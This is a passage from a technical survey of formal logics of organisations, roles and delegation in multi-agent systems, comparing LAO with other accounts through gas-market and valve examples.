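This is enough because the market has no other desires. But the third step assumes that m will act, and the seven items don't show that it will. The proof establishes only that, if agents obey, the assignment of objectives has no gap.

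Earlier in the paper, Dignum and Dignum define "well-defined" differently, by a test of assignment that requires every desired fact to be among the objectives of some role. This test and the test of initiative agree about the gas market but not in general, and the test of assignment is better in both of the following cases. If no role is in charge of repairing leaks but some agent will repair them anyway, the organisation passes the test of initiative and fails the test of assignment. The reverse can happen when roles divide the work. Suppose the market desires that gas is provided and that leaks are repaired, with the monopolist in charge of the first and an inspector in charge of the second. The organisation then also desires the conjunction, so the test of initiative requires a single role with the initiative for both. There may be no such role, although every objective has someone in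 charge of it.

A successful organisation must also be capable of everything it desires. The proof of this for the gas market needs the previous section's repaired definition of group capability, under which a group is capable of φ if φ is false in some world and the group controls facts with a setting that is true in some world and leads to φ in every world where it is true:

1. The trader is capable of buying gas. A setting can logically imply a single fact only by containing it, so the trader controls the fact that gas is bought. In the same way, the shipper controls transport and the local transport manager controls local flow.
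2. Together, the three agents control all three facts, so "gas is bought, is transported and flows locally" is one of their settings.
3. Assume that gas is provided in every world where this setting is true, that there is at least one such world, and that gas is not provided in some other world.
4. The group of three is then capable of providing gas, and so is the organisation they belong to.
5. By the first proof, the monopolist has the initiative.

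The third step has to be an assumption about the whole model. K cannot contain rules, and even if it could, the market's entry in K would not establish this step, because LAO guarantees only that what the organisation knows is true in the present world.

Neither proof uses the objectives of the trader, the shipper or the local transport manager, or the monopolist's power to direct them. The market would still be "successful" without its entire command structure, as long as A25 held. "Successful" therefore means only that the capability exists somewhere in the organisation and that some role has the initiative. Dignum and Dignum also require, for what they call a good organisation, that the objective can reach those who are capable of achieving it.

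### What initiative cannot express

Axiom A24 is Hₐᵣφ → Iᵣφ: if an agent attempts φ in a role, the role has the initiative for φ. Dignum and Dignum interpret it as confining agents to their mandate, so that whatever they do in a role supports the role's objectives. In fact the axiom excludes nothing, because "eventually" in CTL\* includes the present:

1. Suppose a attempts φ now, in role r.
2. Every path from the present world begins at the present world, so on every path there is a moment at which a attempts φ in role r.
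3. By definition, r has the initiative for φ.

Suppose the shipper can sell a factory along the route some of the gas in transit, and tries to, though nobody has put the shipper in charge of selling gas. The attempt gives the role the initiative for the sale, so A24 is satisfied. The same reasoning applies to any misuse of a post, even under the repaired definition of initiative. Initiative is a prediction that someone in the role will act, whereas a mandate depends on what the organisation has assigned.

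To detect an agent that exceeds its mandate, we need to compare its attempts with the objectives its role is in charge of. Flagging every attempt to bring about a fact outside those objectives would be too strict, because the shipper has to open valves to transport gas, and no one lists each valve as an objective. A milder test would flag an attempt to bring about a fact that only other roles are in charge of. It would catch a shipper that starts buying gas, which is the trader's job, but would miss the sale to the factory because no role is in charge of it. To catch the sale, the organisation would have to list the facts that are off limits to each role. Such a list is a set of prohibitions, which LAO lacks because it has no norms.

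Axiom A6 is false under the definition of initiative. According to A6, a role with the initiative for φ and for ψ has the initiative for both together. A counterexample is a gas store that is idle, filling or emptying, with an operator whose actions take it through these three states in a fixed cycle. The operator attempts to fill the store when it is idle and to empty it when it is filling, so the operator's role always has the initiative for each result. The store is never filling and emptying at once, so the operator never attempts both together. If nobody ever tries to put a role in charge of the pair either, the operator's role does not have the initiative for the pair.

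Dropping A6 is not enough, because axioms A7 and A25 together lead to the same difficulty. Suppose the organisation puts the operator's role in charge of filling the store and of emptying it. By A7, the role is then in charge of "the store is filling and emptying", and A25 requires the operator to attempt this impossible result or pass it to another role. LAO therefore mishandles an ordinary job with two tasks that have to be done at different times. Applying A25 only to single facts solves the problem, since the operator then has to attempt each task at some time.

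### Other accounts of what a role contains

In LAO, a role consists of little more than a list of objectives and a place in the order of command. Grossi and colleagues give it three components: objectives, norms and information. An agent that enacts a role acquires its objectives as goals, knows that its norms oblige the agent, and knows its information. Unlike LAO, this account distinguishes what an agent in a role wants from what it ought to do, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on either. The information component is less realistic because agents in this logic can only know what is true, so a role's information can never be false.

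Boella and van der Torre (2007), in *The ontological properties of social roles in multi-agent systems*, treat a role as a description of an agent, with beliefs that represent its expertise and goals that represent its responsibilities. The agent playing the role has to act as if it had these beliefs and goals. Boella and van der Torre's *A Foundational Ontology of Organizations and Roles* gives the example of an advocate who privately believes a client is guilty but has to defend the client as innocent. The role's beliefs can be false because they are separate from the player's.

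Boella and van der Torre also hold that a role depends on its institution by definition, because the institution's definition contains the role's. There is no president without a state, and a presidential state without a president would be a different kind of state. In LAO, each organisation selects its roles from one common set of possible roles, so "shipper" can be the same role in two markets, whereas Boella and van der Torre would count two roles. It is less clear whether, on their view, the shipper's role survives when liberalisation removes the monopolist. The market's definition has changed, which suggests that its roles have changed too, but in the *Foundational Ontology* they accept that an organisation can close a department without losing its identity.

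They also depart from LAO in how they treat power. A role gives its player the power to act on the institution, on the role itself and on other roles. A director, for example, can commit the department to pay by signing an order, take on new responsibilities, or give an employee a command. These actions depend on rules by which one thing counts as another, an idea they take from the philosopher John Searle. The signature binds the department only because the institution has a rule that it counts as the department's commitment. LAO stipulates the extra capabilities that come with a role, without explaining why a signature has an effect inside the organisation but not outside it.

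Boella and van der Torre treat roles as agents, so in their account a role can play a role, as when an employee becomes a project leader. Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, rejects this. In his account, which draws on joint work with Olga Pacheco, only agents act, and a role is a capacity in which they do so. The formula Eₐ:ᵣφ means that a, acting in role r, brings about φ. In one of his examples, a company administrator may drive the company's car on duty but perhaps not on holiday. Who pays for an accident may depend on whether the administrator was on duty, even though the driving was the same.

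LAO's paired labels make a similar distinction, but the modeller has to supply them. Carmo uses further "counts as" rules to determine the role in which an agent acted. For example, a notary always acts as a notary when signing legal documents, and whatever a company's president does inside the company's building may count as done in the role of president. Someone who sells a building may first have to show proof of ownership.

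Carmo ties roles to objectives through obligations. A role is obliged to bring about φ if every agent that holds the role ought to bring about φ while acting in it. An organisation can have a rule that its president inherits some of the organisation's obligations, and this rule serves the same purpose as LAO's list of objectives. The agent may still fail to comply. If two companies hold the role of shipper, each of them has the obligation, whereas in LAO it is enough for one of them to act. If nobody holds the role, the obligation binds no one, which causes no contradiction but leaves no one answerable for the task.

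Three frameworks for building multi-agent systems differ in how much they put into a role:

- AGR (Agent/Group/Role) is the minimal model with which Ferber and colleagues illustrate their organisation-centred principles. It defines roles within groups.
- MOISE+, by Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier, separates roles from objectives. It bundles goals into missions and then states which roles may or must commit to which missions.
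- OperA, from Virginia Dignum's doctoral thesis of 2004, gives a role objectives, rights and norms. An agent takes up the role by agreeing a contract, which can adapt the terms to that agent. LAO takes its notion of a role-enacting agent from OperA but leaves out the contract.

### One agent in two conflicting roles

Suppose one company is both the trader and the local transport manager. Its objective as trader is a full pipeline, and its objective as local transport manager is spare capacity in the same pipeline. No possible world satisfies both objectives. The accounts differ greatly in how they treat this company.

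| Account | Can the company hold both roles? | What becomes of the conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| LAO | yes | the company attempts both results, in turn or even at once |
| Grossi and colleagues | no | the description is inconsistent |
| Boella and van der Torre | yes | the company's own priorities decide |
| Carmo | yes, unless the roles are declared incompatible | the company has both obligations and must violate one |
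| AGR | yes | the company deals with it internally |
| MOISE+ | only if the specification lists the roles as compatible | the designer can exclude it in advance |
| OperA | yes, if the contracts allow it | the parties can settle it in the contracts, if they foresee it |

In LAO, the company can attempt to fill the pipeline on the transitions it influences as the trader, and to free capacity on those it influences as the local transport manager. If we ignore the roles, it attempts neither, because its transitions don't all lead to the same result. This is a reasonable model of an organisation whose roles conflict, although LAO can't express which role should take priority.

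The definitions don't support axiom A13, under which an agent that attempts φ attempts it in every role it plays. Attempting something in a role requires influencing at least one transition in that role. Suppose the company acts only as the trader today and attempts to fill the pipeline. A13 implies that it is also attempting to fill the pipeline as the local transport manager, whose objective is the opposite. Dignum and Dignum justify A13 by observing that the transitions an agent influences in one role are among those it influences overall, but they overlook the case in which it influences none in that role. The axiom becomes true if we limit it to roles in which the agent is currently acting.

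In Grossi and colleagues' logic, the conflict is a contradiction, because the company would have both objectives among its goals and there must be at least one world in which all of an agent's goals are true. The company can't resolve the conflict by giving up one of the roles, since the same agents play the same roles in every world. A designer who checks the specification will therefore discover the clash before building anything. But people most need to reason about conflicts of interest in organisations that already have them, and the logic can't describe those organisations.

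Boella and van der Torre avoid the contradiction by leaving each role's goals with the role and giving every agent a ranking of motivations. In their running example, the agent ranks its own desire and goal first, then the institution's goal, and the role's goal last. The ranking need not cover every pair of goals, so some conflicts may remain unresolved. It reflects the agent's preferences, which may differ from the organisation's.

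Carmo has to depart from standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, to describe the company as obliged to do both. In the standard logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, and obligations never conflict. If the trader ought to fill the pipeline, then nobody is permitted to bring about the opposite, so the local transport manager could not be obliged to free capacity. Carmo therefore favours a weaker logic, in which not everything that follows from an obligation is itself obligatory. The company then has two obligations, each attached to a role, and when it violates one, the formula shows in which role it failed.

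## What passes from one agent to another in delegation?

A company with two conflicting objectives can escape the conflict by delegating one of them to another agent. Theories of delegation disagree about what passes to that agent. Suppose that x, the supervisor of a pumping station, gives a technician, y, the task of opening a valve. In LAO, y's role is then in charge of the valve's being open. Other logics describe the same event as a change in who is responsible for the result, or in who controls the valve. The choice of logic matters most for x, who may keep all of what is delegated or none of it.

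### Passing on the charge

LAO's one rule about delegation is that if role r is in charge of φ and can make demands on role q, then any agent playing r is capable of putting q in charge of φ. Dignum and Dignum call this the power of delegation. Because it is only a capability, the agent might never use it, and another agent might block the attempt.

No one can have this power if the definition of capability is taken literally. Capability requires a setting of facts that logically implies the result, and no setting of ordinary facts logically implies that a role is in charge of something. A modeller can avoid this problem by adding a fact for each possible assignment, such as "the technician has the valve job", and requiring the implication to hold in every world of the model instead of as a matter of logic.

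The rule also lets an agent delegate only whole objectives, not parts of them. Before liberalisation, the monopolist in the gas market was in charge only of providing gas. The rule therefore lets it put the trader in charge of providing gas, but not of buying it. In the published run of the liberalised market, the trader puts the shipper in charge of transporting gas, although the trader is in charge only of buying and providing it. The run doesn't need this step, because the shipper is in charge of transport from the start. To describe managers who divide up work, LAO would need a record of which results are parts of others, and a rule that whoever is in charge of the whole can delegate the parts.

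The rule also leaves open whether x stays in charge once y is in charge. If x does, axiom A25 still applies to x, so x must keep attempting the result or passing it on for as long as its role has the objective. If x stops being in charge at the handover, it can no longer delegate this task, because only a role in charge can do so. If the technician then falls ill, x can't give the job to a second technician, although it still commands both.

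### Good and efficient organisations

Dignum and Dignum call an organisation good if, whenever it is capable of φ and a group of roles has the initiative for φ, that group can make demands on roles whose players are capable of φ. The two groups may be the same, so a role whose players can do the work themselves meets the condition. The old gas market is good because the monopolist commands the three roles whose players can together provide gas. This result depends on the monopolist's authority, unlike the proofs that the market is well-defined and successful.

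Suppose a role has the initiative for a result that none of its players can achieve, but the organisation knows that an agent in a subordinate role can. In an efficient organisation, a player of the first role must then see to it that the subordinate role is in charge of that result.

Dignum and Dignum say that the liberalised gas market is not efficient, because it has no knowledge of its members' capabilities. But under their definition, an organisation without such knowledge is automatically efficient, because the definition imposes a requirement only where the organisation knows what its members can do. To match their verdict, the definition would also have to require the organisation to know who is capable of achieving each of its objectives.

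LAO can't describe some of the mistakes that an efficient organisation is supposed to avoid. Suppose x puts y in charge of the valve, but y will never be capable of opening it and has no one to pass the job to. A25 requires y to attempt the task or pass it on, so no model of LAO contains this situation, provided that passing a task to oneself doesn't count. A manager in LAO can give a task to the wrong subordinate only if that subordinate later becomes capable or finds someone else to take it.

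### A task that nobody attempts

The definition of a good organisation requires only that a task can reach a capable agent, so agents may keep passing the task on without ever attempting it. Dignum and Dignum are therefore wrong to say it follows immediately from the definition that, if a role has the initiative for a result, the organisation will sooner or later attempt it.

Suppose a pumping station has a day engineer and a night engineer, who can make demands on each other. Each is capable of opening the valve and of putting either role in charge of it. The model has three worlds:

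- in w₁ the valve is shut and the day engineer is in charge of opening it;
- in w₂ the valve is shut and the night engineer is in charge of opening it;
- in w₃ the valve is open and the day engineer is in charge of keeping it open.

The only transition from w₁ leads to w₂ and has the day engineer's label. The only transition from w₂ leads back to w₁ and has the night engineer's label. From w₃, the day engineer keeps the valve open forever, but no transition leads to w₃ from w₁ or w₂.

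At w₁ the day engineer attempts to put the night engineer in charge, and succeeds. At w₂ the night engineer does the same for the day engineer. Each role therefore has the initiative at both worlds, as A25 requires. Starting from w₁, nobody ever attempts to open the valve. The organisation is still well-defined, because someone always has the initiative for its one objective, and successful, because both engineers are capable of achieving it. It is good, because each engineer can make demands on a capable role, and efficient, because the requirement to pass a task on applies only to roles whose players can't do it themselves.

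The same thing can happen in the liberalised gas market, where all three roles are in charge of providing gas and can make demands on one another. Under the unrepaired definition of initiative, it can happen even with a single role, which puts itself in charge again at each step. The repaired definition rules out this single-role case, but not the case of the two engineers.

Limiting the number of handovers solves the problem. We can define initiative in stages:

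- A role has 0-initiative for φ if on every path there is a moment at which some agent playing the role attempts φ in it.
- For n of at least 1, a role has n-initiative for φ if on every path there is a moment at which either some agent playing the role attempts φ in it, or another role that it can make demands on is in charge of φ and has (n − 1)-initiative for φ.

If a role has n-initiative for φ, every path reaches an attempt at φ by some agent. For n = 0 this is part of the definition. For larger n, every path reaches either an attempt or a world in which another role has (n − 1)-initiative, and by induction every path from that world reaches an attempt. If A25 requires n-initiative for some fixed n, it rules out the two engineers, who don't have it for any n.

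Because LAO's dependency relation is transitive, any role that a chain of command can reach is also one handover away, so a limit of n = 1 is enough wherever a single subordinate can do the whole job. The new definition also no longer counts failed handovers as initiative. However, it sets no deadline, so each role may still hold a task indefinitely before acting.

### Sharing responsibility

*A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) models delegation so that an agent gives nothing up when it delegates a task. Its language has two operators. S(x, A) means that x is responsible for achieving the state of affairs A, and T(x, α) means that x is responsible for the action α being carried out. Agent x can use S to delegate "the tank is full" to y and let y choose the method, or use T to delegate "open the valve" without stating the purpose. Neither operator specifies who does the work, so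 if α is opening the valve, x may satisfy T(x, α) by ordering y to open it. If x has to open it in person, the action inside the operator must name x as its agent.

Responsibility here implies success, since A follows from S(x, A), whereas an agent in LAO can be in charge of something and fail to achieve it. S and T describe who can take the credit or blame for something that has come about, not a duty that y has yet to perform.

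For delegation, Norman and Reed put one operator inside another. S(x, S(y, A)) means that x is responsible for y's being responsible for A. Since responsibility implies success, y is then responsible for A. To find out what this makes x, Norman and Reed turn to a legal maxim that the logician Brian Chellas had brought into the logic of action: *qui facit per alium facit per se*, or whoever acts through another acts himself. They express it as two axioms:

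- QS: S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A)
- QT: S(x, T(y, α)) → T(x, α)

The axioms can add responsibility but never remove it, although Norman and Reed describe delegation as a transfer. For example, after a technician opens a valve on a supervisor's orders, both are responsible.

QS is redundant, because it follows from their other principles:

1. S(y, A) implies A, so S(y, A) is equivalent to "S(y, A) and A".
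2. Equivalent sentences can replace each other inside S. Hence S(x, S(y, A)) is equivalent to S(x, "S(y, A) and A").
3. By another of their axioms, whoever is responsible for a conjunction is responsible for each part. Hence x is responsible for A.

Anyone who accepts these principles has to accept the maxim for states of affairs, whatever they think of the law. The argument also exposes a weakness, since it doesn't use the fact that x acted through y. Steps 2 and 3 make x responsible for every logical consequence of whatever x is responsible for, including that the valve is either open or shut. Norman and Reed accept this by leaving out the rule that nobody is responsible for a logical truth. Combined with a similar axiom about conjunctions, that rule makes LAO's printed axioms collapse. QT leads from S to T, so it doesn't follow in the same way and is a substantive assumption.

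### Can anyone see to another's action?

Norman and Reed remark that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff, who founded stit logic, cannot accept the two axioms. Chellas had shown that in their logic one agent never sees to it that another agent sees to something. The reason is that agents' choices are independent. The argument is simplest in deliberative stit, where results must be avoidable:

1. Suppose x's choice guarantees that y sees to it that the valve is open.
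2. The valve might then have stayed shut. Some outcome in which it is shut belongs to one of y's options, say waiting.
3. Because choices are independent, y can wait whatever x has chosen. Some outcome is therefore compatible both with x's choice and with y's waiting.
4. In that outcome y does not see to it that the valve is open, because waiting doesn't guarantee that. So x's choice didn't guarantee that y would see to it.

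Strictly speaking, this makes QS trivially true in stit, since its first part is never satisfied, so Belnap and Perloff have to reject the idea that it ever applies rather than QS itself. The disagreement is about what "sees to it" means. If it means guaranteeing a result, the stit analysis is correct, because an order can't guarantee the free action of its recipient. An organisation that wants to know who was behind something that has already happened needs the weaker notion, which Norman and Reed supply.

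The axioms also extend to responsibility over time. F A means that A is true at some time in some possible future, so it expresses a possibility, unlike LAO's diamond. The future version of QS is S(x, F S(y, A)) → S(x, F A). This means that if x is responsible for the possibility that y will be responsible for A, then x is responsible for the possibility of A. A stronger version would have the conclusion F S(x, A), which means that x may come to be responsible for A itself.

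Norman and Reed illustrate the difference with a psychiatric consultant who releases a patient from a secure ward. The patient goes home and murders his family. Suppose the murder was possible if and only if the patient could be at home. Under the weaker axiom, the consultant is responsible for the possibility of the murder, which might support a charge of negligence. The stronger axiom implies that the consultant may be responsible for the murder itself, and Norman and Reed reject it because courts generally would. Even the weaker conclusion requires the "if and only if" to be a law of the model, because their rule for replacing one sentence with another inside S applies only when the two are equivalent in general, not just in this case.

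### Delegation by command

The axioms show what follows when x is responsible for y's responsibility, but not how this comes about. Norman and Reed's main answer is that x gives a command. In the case of the valve, the steps are these:

1. The supervisor intends to be responsible for the opening of the valve.
2. The supervisor, who has authority over the technician, commands the technician to be responsible for it. The command places the technician under an obligation.
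3. The technician satisfies the command "whole-heartedly", for example by opening the valve.
4. By a rule of inference, the supervisor is now responsible for the technician's being responsible.
5. By QT, the supervisor is responsible for the opening of the valve, as intended.

The term "whole-hearted" comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin's book *Imperatives* (1987). If a gust of wind blows the valve open, the supervisor gets the outcome they ordered, but the technician hasn't carried out the order. Hamblin's definition uses strategies, which tell an agent what to do at each time given everything that has happened so far. A strategy is for a particular command if the command is satisfied in every world in which the agent follows that strategy. A partial strategy for the command is a set of such strategies among which the agent has yet to choose. An agent satisfies a command whole-heartedly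 if, at every time after receiving it, the agent has a partial strategy for it and does something which that partial strategy allows.

This definition, as Norman and Reed state it, has a loophole for commands without a deadline. The technician can adopt the strategy "wait today and open the valve tomorrow" every morning and follow it that day. The technician then always has a strategy and acts on it, but the valve stays shut. The technician is doing alone what the two engineers did together. The rule in step 4 would then produce a contradiction, since responsibility for opening the valve implies that someone opens it. A deadline closes the loophole, because on the last day every strategy for the command involves opening the valve.

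The definition also restricts how the technician can pass the job on. Norman and Reed allow the technician to satisfy the command by commanding an apprentice, z, but a strategy for a command has to work in every world in which the technician follows it, including those in which the apprentice does nothing. Telling the apprentice and going home is therefore not a strategy for the command, unless the model rules out disobedience. The technician could instead plan to tell the apprentice, check at noon, and open the valve if it is still shut, which is a strategy if nothing can stop the technician from opening it.

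Sometimes x chooses y for y's skill and doesn't want y to delegate the job to anyone else. Norman and Reed can't express this by prohibiting a "delegating" action, because people delegate by requests, orders, hints and many other means. Instead, the supervisor adds a condition to the command that the technician must be responsible for opening the valve and must not be responsible for any other agent being responsible for it. The technician isn't at fault if the apprentice already had instructions from someone else. The opposite condition, that the technician must make someone else responsible, covers orders such as "find a plumber who can do this properly". LAO can't express either condition, because any role that is in charge of an objective and has subordinates can pass the objective on.

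### Delegation without agreement

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), describe a weak form of delegation in which nothing has to pass from x to y, not even a command. For example, x may notice that y opens the valve every morning and make plans that depend on it without telling y. In their view, delegation begins when x includes y's action in a plan, and only the strong form requires an agreement between the two.

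Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, also begin with the delegator's mind, but they call the unspoken plan of a delegator x reliance, not delegation. To delegate an action to y, x must also intend to let y know about the plan and have the authority to permit y to act, and y must previously have been forbidden to do the action. For example, a car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car permits the mechanic to do something otherwise forbidden, though the mechanic can still refuse. In a stronger form of delegation, the delegator imposes an obligation instead of granting a permission. An employee sent to a press meeting by the company's president, for instance, cannot refuse.

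Requiring a previous prohibition explains why delegating is more than asking, but it excludes too much. If the technician has standing permission to open any valve at the station, the supervisor can order the technician to open this one but can't delegate the job as an offer the technician may refuse. Longin and Nguyen would have to call such an offer a mere request. Their theory also requires x to think it possible that y will do the action, but Norman and Reed point out that a teacher may reasonably give students a task the teacher doesn't believe they are competent to complete.

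The theories also differ on what is delegated. As Norman and Reed report, Castelfranchi and Falcone take it to be a task paired with a goal, so agent x delegates "open the valve in order to fill the tank" to agent y. Norman and Reed object that x may care only that the tank is filled, or may order y to open the valve without giving a reason. They use separate operators for tasks and goals, which cover both cases and can be combined when x cares about both. But these operators don't represent x's beliefs or trust, so they can't explain why x chose y.

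### Giving away control

DCL-PC, the version of CL-PC in which control can pass from one agent to another, does not model minds, commands or responsibility. As in CL-PC, each fact, called a variable, has exactly one controller. The basic action is "x gives p to y", which x can perform only if x controls p. Afterwards y controls p and x does not, but the value of p stays the same, just as a shut valve stays shut when someone else takes control of it.

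Suppose p means that the valve is open, q that the pump is running and r that the alarm is on. All three are false. The supervisor, x, controls p and q, and the technician, y, controls r. The table shows what each can bring about if nobody else changes anything.

| Result | Before x gives p to y | After |
|---|---|---|
| x: valve open and pump running | yes | no |
| x: valve shut and pump running | yes | yes |
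| y: valve open and alarm on | no | yes |
| x and y together: valve open, pump running and alarm on | yes | yes |

The result in the second row depends on the valve already being shut and nobody else changing it, since x no longer controls it. In the last row nothing changes, because a transfer within a group leaves the group with the same variables. Van der Hoek and colleagues show more generally that a group can bring about a combination of facts exactly when its members could give all their variables to one member, who could then bring it about alone.

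Agents can combine transfers into programs, using sequences, choices, tests and repetition. In one example, a ring of agents shares a single variable, and each agent has a flag to signal that it wants control. An agent that holds the variable passes it to the next agent in the ring whose flag is up. Van der Hoek and colleagues show that an agent with its flag up will control the variable after one round of such steps. This guarantee holds because the program fixes who receives the variable and when the round ends.

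In this logic, y cannot refuse the variable and x cannot take it back, whereas most delegation at work is easier to revoke. Only y can undo the delegation, by returning the variable, which leaves everything as it was before.

### Control over who has control

Van der Hoek and colleagues use the term "first-order control" for setting the value of a variable. Before the transfer, x can also decide whether the sentence "y controls p" will be true, which is second-order control. x makes the sentence true by giving p to y, which no setting of the valve or the pump could do. The supervisor has second-order control over the valve and the pump, but not over the alarm, which belongs to the technician.

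They define control in this wider sense as follows. Let giveₓ\* be the program in which x gives away any number of its variables, to anyone, and let ◇ₓφ mean that x can make φ true by resetting the variables it controls. The diamond here concerns x's power, not the future. Then x controls φ, in the wider sense, if both of these are true:

- ⟨giveₓ\*⟩◇ₓφ: x has some way to distribute its variables after which it can make φ true;
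- ⟨giveₓ\*⟩◇ₓ¬φ: x has some way to distribute them after which it can make φ false.

The definition has x give variables away before setting the ones it keeps, and this order matters. Suppose a valve is shut, x controls it, and φ is "the valve is open and y controls it". If x gives the valve to y first, x can no longer open it, so by the definition x lacks control of φ. Yet x could make φ true by opening the valve and then handing it over. We can fix the definition by reversing the order, to ◇ₓ⟨giveₓ\*⟩φ and ◇ₓ⟨giveₓ\*⟩¬φ. With this order, x can still achieve anything it could by giving first, because it can set the variables it keeps before giving the others away.

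In DCL-PC, anyone who can set a variable can also give it away. Van der Hoek and colleagues note that people often want to separate these powers, for example to let someone make a choice for them without letting that person pass it on. They sketch a variant with two allocations. One records who can set each variable, and the other, which never changes, records who can reassign it. If x keeps the right to reassign the valve, the technician can open and shut it but can't pass it to the apprentice, and x can take it back at any time. Norman and Reed's condition on commands serves the same purpose. The technician can break that condition, but can't make a transfer that the model doesn't allow. Van der Hoek and colleagues also suggest adding further levels, so that agents could transfer the right to reassign.

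Norman and Reed criticise the original work on transferring control for not dealing with groups, unspecified means, responsibility or communication. The objection about groups is weaker now that DCL-PC includes programs by which members of one group give variables to members of another. But each variable still ends up with a single agent, so two technicians can't be given joint control of one valve.

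### Splitting an agent's powers

*Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL* (Guelev, 2014) allows joint control. It adds an operator to ATL which expresses that an agent could divide its powers among a set of new sub-agents so that a given condition holds. The sub-agents replace the original agent, and every combination of their actions counts as one of the original agent's actions. Each of the original agent's actions corresponds to at least one such combination. Together the sub-agents can therefore do exactly what the original agent could do, though each of them may be able to do much less.

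Suppose the supervisor has two actions, opening the valve and holding it shut, and splits into two sub-agents who each turn a key or leave it. Turning both keys counts as opening the valve, and any other combination counts as holding it shut, so either sub-agent can keep it shut, but neither can open it alone. With three sub-agents and a majority vote, any two can open the valve or keep it shut. Guelev shows that an agent can always be divided by majority vote with respect to a result that it can ensure and that isn't bound to happen anyway.

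Splitting becomes delegation when one of the parts joins another agent. In Guelev's example, agent i can unlock a door and agent j can't. Suppose i can split into a key and a remainder, where the remainder can't unlock the door but j and the key together can. Then i can hand over its power to unlock the door. The formula treats the key as an agent and j with the key as a coalition. In another example, a vendor splits into a salesperson and a delivery team. The salesperson and the customer can agree on a purchase, after which the delivery team and the customer can ensure delivery at the next step.

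Guelev distinguishes this from delegation proper, in which the giver and the receiver coexist. After the split there is no vendor left to supervise the delivery team, and the sub-agents may pursue goals of their own. The operator suits designing an organisation better than describing an order within one, because it lets a designer check whether some division of a post's powers would have the desired effect before deciding who gets which part.

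### What the giver keeps

An organisation can put an agent in charge of a task without giving them the control needed to do it, or give them that control without putting them in charge. For example, a technician who is in charge of a valve but has no access to it can't do the job. A technician who has access but isn't in charge can open the valve, though nobody has asked them to. A theory that represents only charge or only control can't distinguish these cases. Theories differ even more over what is left for the supervisor after delegation.

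| Account | What y gains | What x keeps |
|---|---|---|
| LAO | charge of the objective | authority over y; also the charge, unless the modeller removes it |
| Norman and Reed | responsibility for the result | full responsibility for the same result |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone, weak form | nothing; y may not even know | everything, including the risk that y will stop |
| Longin and Nguyen | permission to act, or an obligation | the goal, and the authority to grant permission or give orders |
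| DCL-PC | sole control of the variable | its other variables |
| DCL-PC with separate rights | the power to set the variable | the right to reassign it |
| Guelev | a sub-agent with part of x's powers, as a partner | x survives only as its remaining sub-agents |

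## What makes an organisation a hierarchy or a network?

People usually describe an organisation's overall pattern of delegation as a hierarchy or a network, words that suggest a pyramid or a web. In LAO, the type also depends on which roles are in charge of the organisation's own objectives, as opposed to the smaller tasks that contribute to them.

### The two definitions

Dignum and Dignum call an organisation a hierarchy if it has a group M of roles, the managers, that satisfies conditions H1 to H3 below. M must contain at least one role, but not all of them. An organisation is a network if it satisfies N1 to N3. In these conditions, R is the set of roles, D is the set of organisational objectives, and Obj(r) is the set of objectives that role r is in charge of. r ≤ q means r can make demands on q.

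| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | for every m in M, some φ in D is in Obj(m) | every manager is in charge of an organisational objective |
| H2 | for every φ in D, some m in M has φ in Obj(m) | every organisational objective has a manager in charge of it |
| H3 | for every r in R but not in M, some m in M has m ≤ r | every other role has a manager who can make demands on it |
| N1 | for every r in R, Obj(r) ∩ D ≠ ∅ | every role is in charge of an organisational objective |
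| N2 | for every φ in D, some r in R has φ in Obj(r) | every organisational objective has a role in charge of it |
| N3 | for every r in R, some s in R has r ≤ s | every role can make demands on some role |

The conditions must hold in every world of the model, although M may differ from world to world. Dignum and Dignum also define three special cases:

- A flat hierarchy has a single manager m, with m ≤ r for every role r, and there is no role s other than m with s ≤ r.
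- A fully connected network has r ≤ s for every pair of roles r and s.
- A team is a network in which r ≤ s always implies s ≤ r.

The old gas market shows why objectives matter as much as command. Suppose the state had put the shipper in charge of providing gas but left the monopolist in command of the other three roles. The organisation chart would look the same, but the market would not be a hierarchy. The shipper would be the only role with an organisational objective, so it would have to be the only manager, and it can't make demands on any other role.

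The test of assignment for a well-defined organisation requires every organisational objective to have some role in charge of it. Hierarchies and networks always pass this test because H2 and N2 both imply that condition.

The formal definitions require less than the descriptions that accompany them. Dignum and Dignum informally describe a hierarchy as an organisation whose managers know the objectives and delegate them to subordinates with the capabilities and resources to achieve them. The formal definition has no condition about knowledge, capabilities or resources, so an organisation whose subordinates have no capabilities can still be a hierarchy, although it would not be successful.

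### The gas market before and after liberalisation

Before liberalisation, only the monopolist was in charge of providing gas, the market's one organisational objective. Afterwards, the three remaining roles were all in charge of that objective as well as their own tasks, and could make demands on one another. Dignum and Dignum present this as a change from a hierarchy to a network, which they consider more flexible. The table shows whether each condition holds, with the monopolist as the manager before liberalisation and the trader as the manager after it.

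| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | yes: the monopolist is in charge of providing gas | yes: the trader is in charge of providing gas |
| H2 | yes: there is no other organisational objective | yes: there is no other organisational objective |
| H3 | yes: the monopolist commands the other three roles | yes: the trader can make demands on the other two roles |
| N1 | no: the other three roles have only their own tasks | yes: all three roles are in charge of providing gas |
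| N2 | yes | yes |
| N3 | yes, but only because every role can make demands on itself | yes |

The old market is a hierarchy and not a network, as intended. The liberalised market is both a hierarchy and a network. The shipper or the local transport manager could replace the trader as sole manager, and any two of the three roles could be managers together.

A fully connected network is also a hierarchy if one role could be removed and every organisational objective would still have a role in charge of it. The remaining roles then qualify as the managers. The liberalised market would be only a network if each of its three roles had sole charge of a different organisational objective. If M could contain every role, every network would be a hierarchy, because H3 would hold trivially.

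### The trader's delegations

Dignum and Dignum illustrate how the liberalised market works with a run in which the trader takes the lead:

1. The trader is in charge of providing gas and has the initiative for buying, transporting and locally distributing it.
2. The trader sees to it that the shipper is in charge of transporting gas.
3. The trader sees to it that the local transport manager is in charge of local flow.
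4. Each role now has the initiative for its own part, and its agent is capable of that part.
5. The three agents attempt their parts at later moments and succeed, so gas is provided.

Step 1 has a gap. Axiom A25 gives the trader the initiative for providing gas, not for the three parts. Under the market's rule, the parts together amount to providing gas, but this doesn't imply that an agent pursuing that goal will pursue these parts, since there might be another way to provide gas, such as drawing on a store. The modeller therefore has to add the trader's plan as an assumption.

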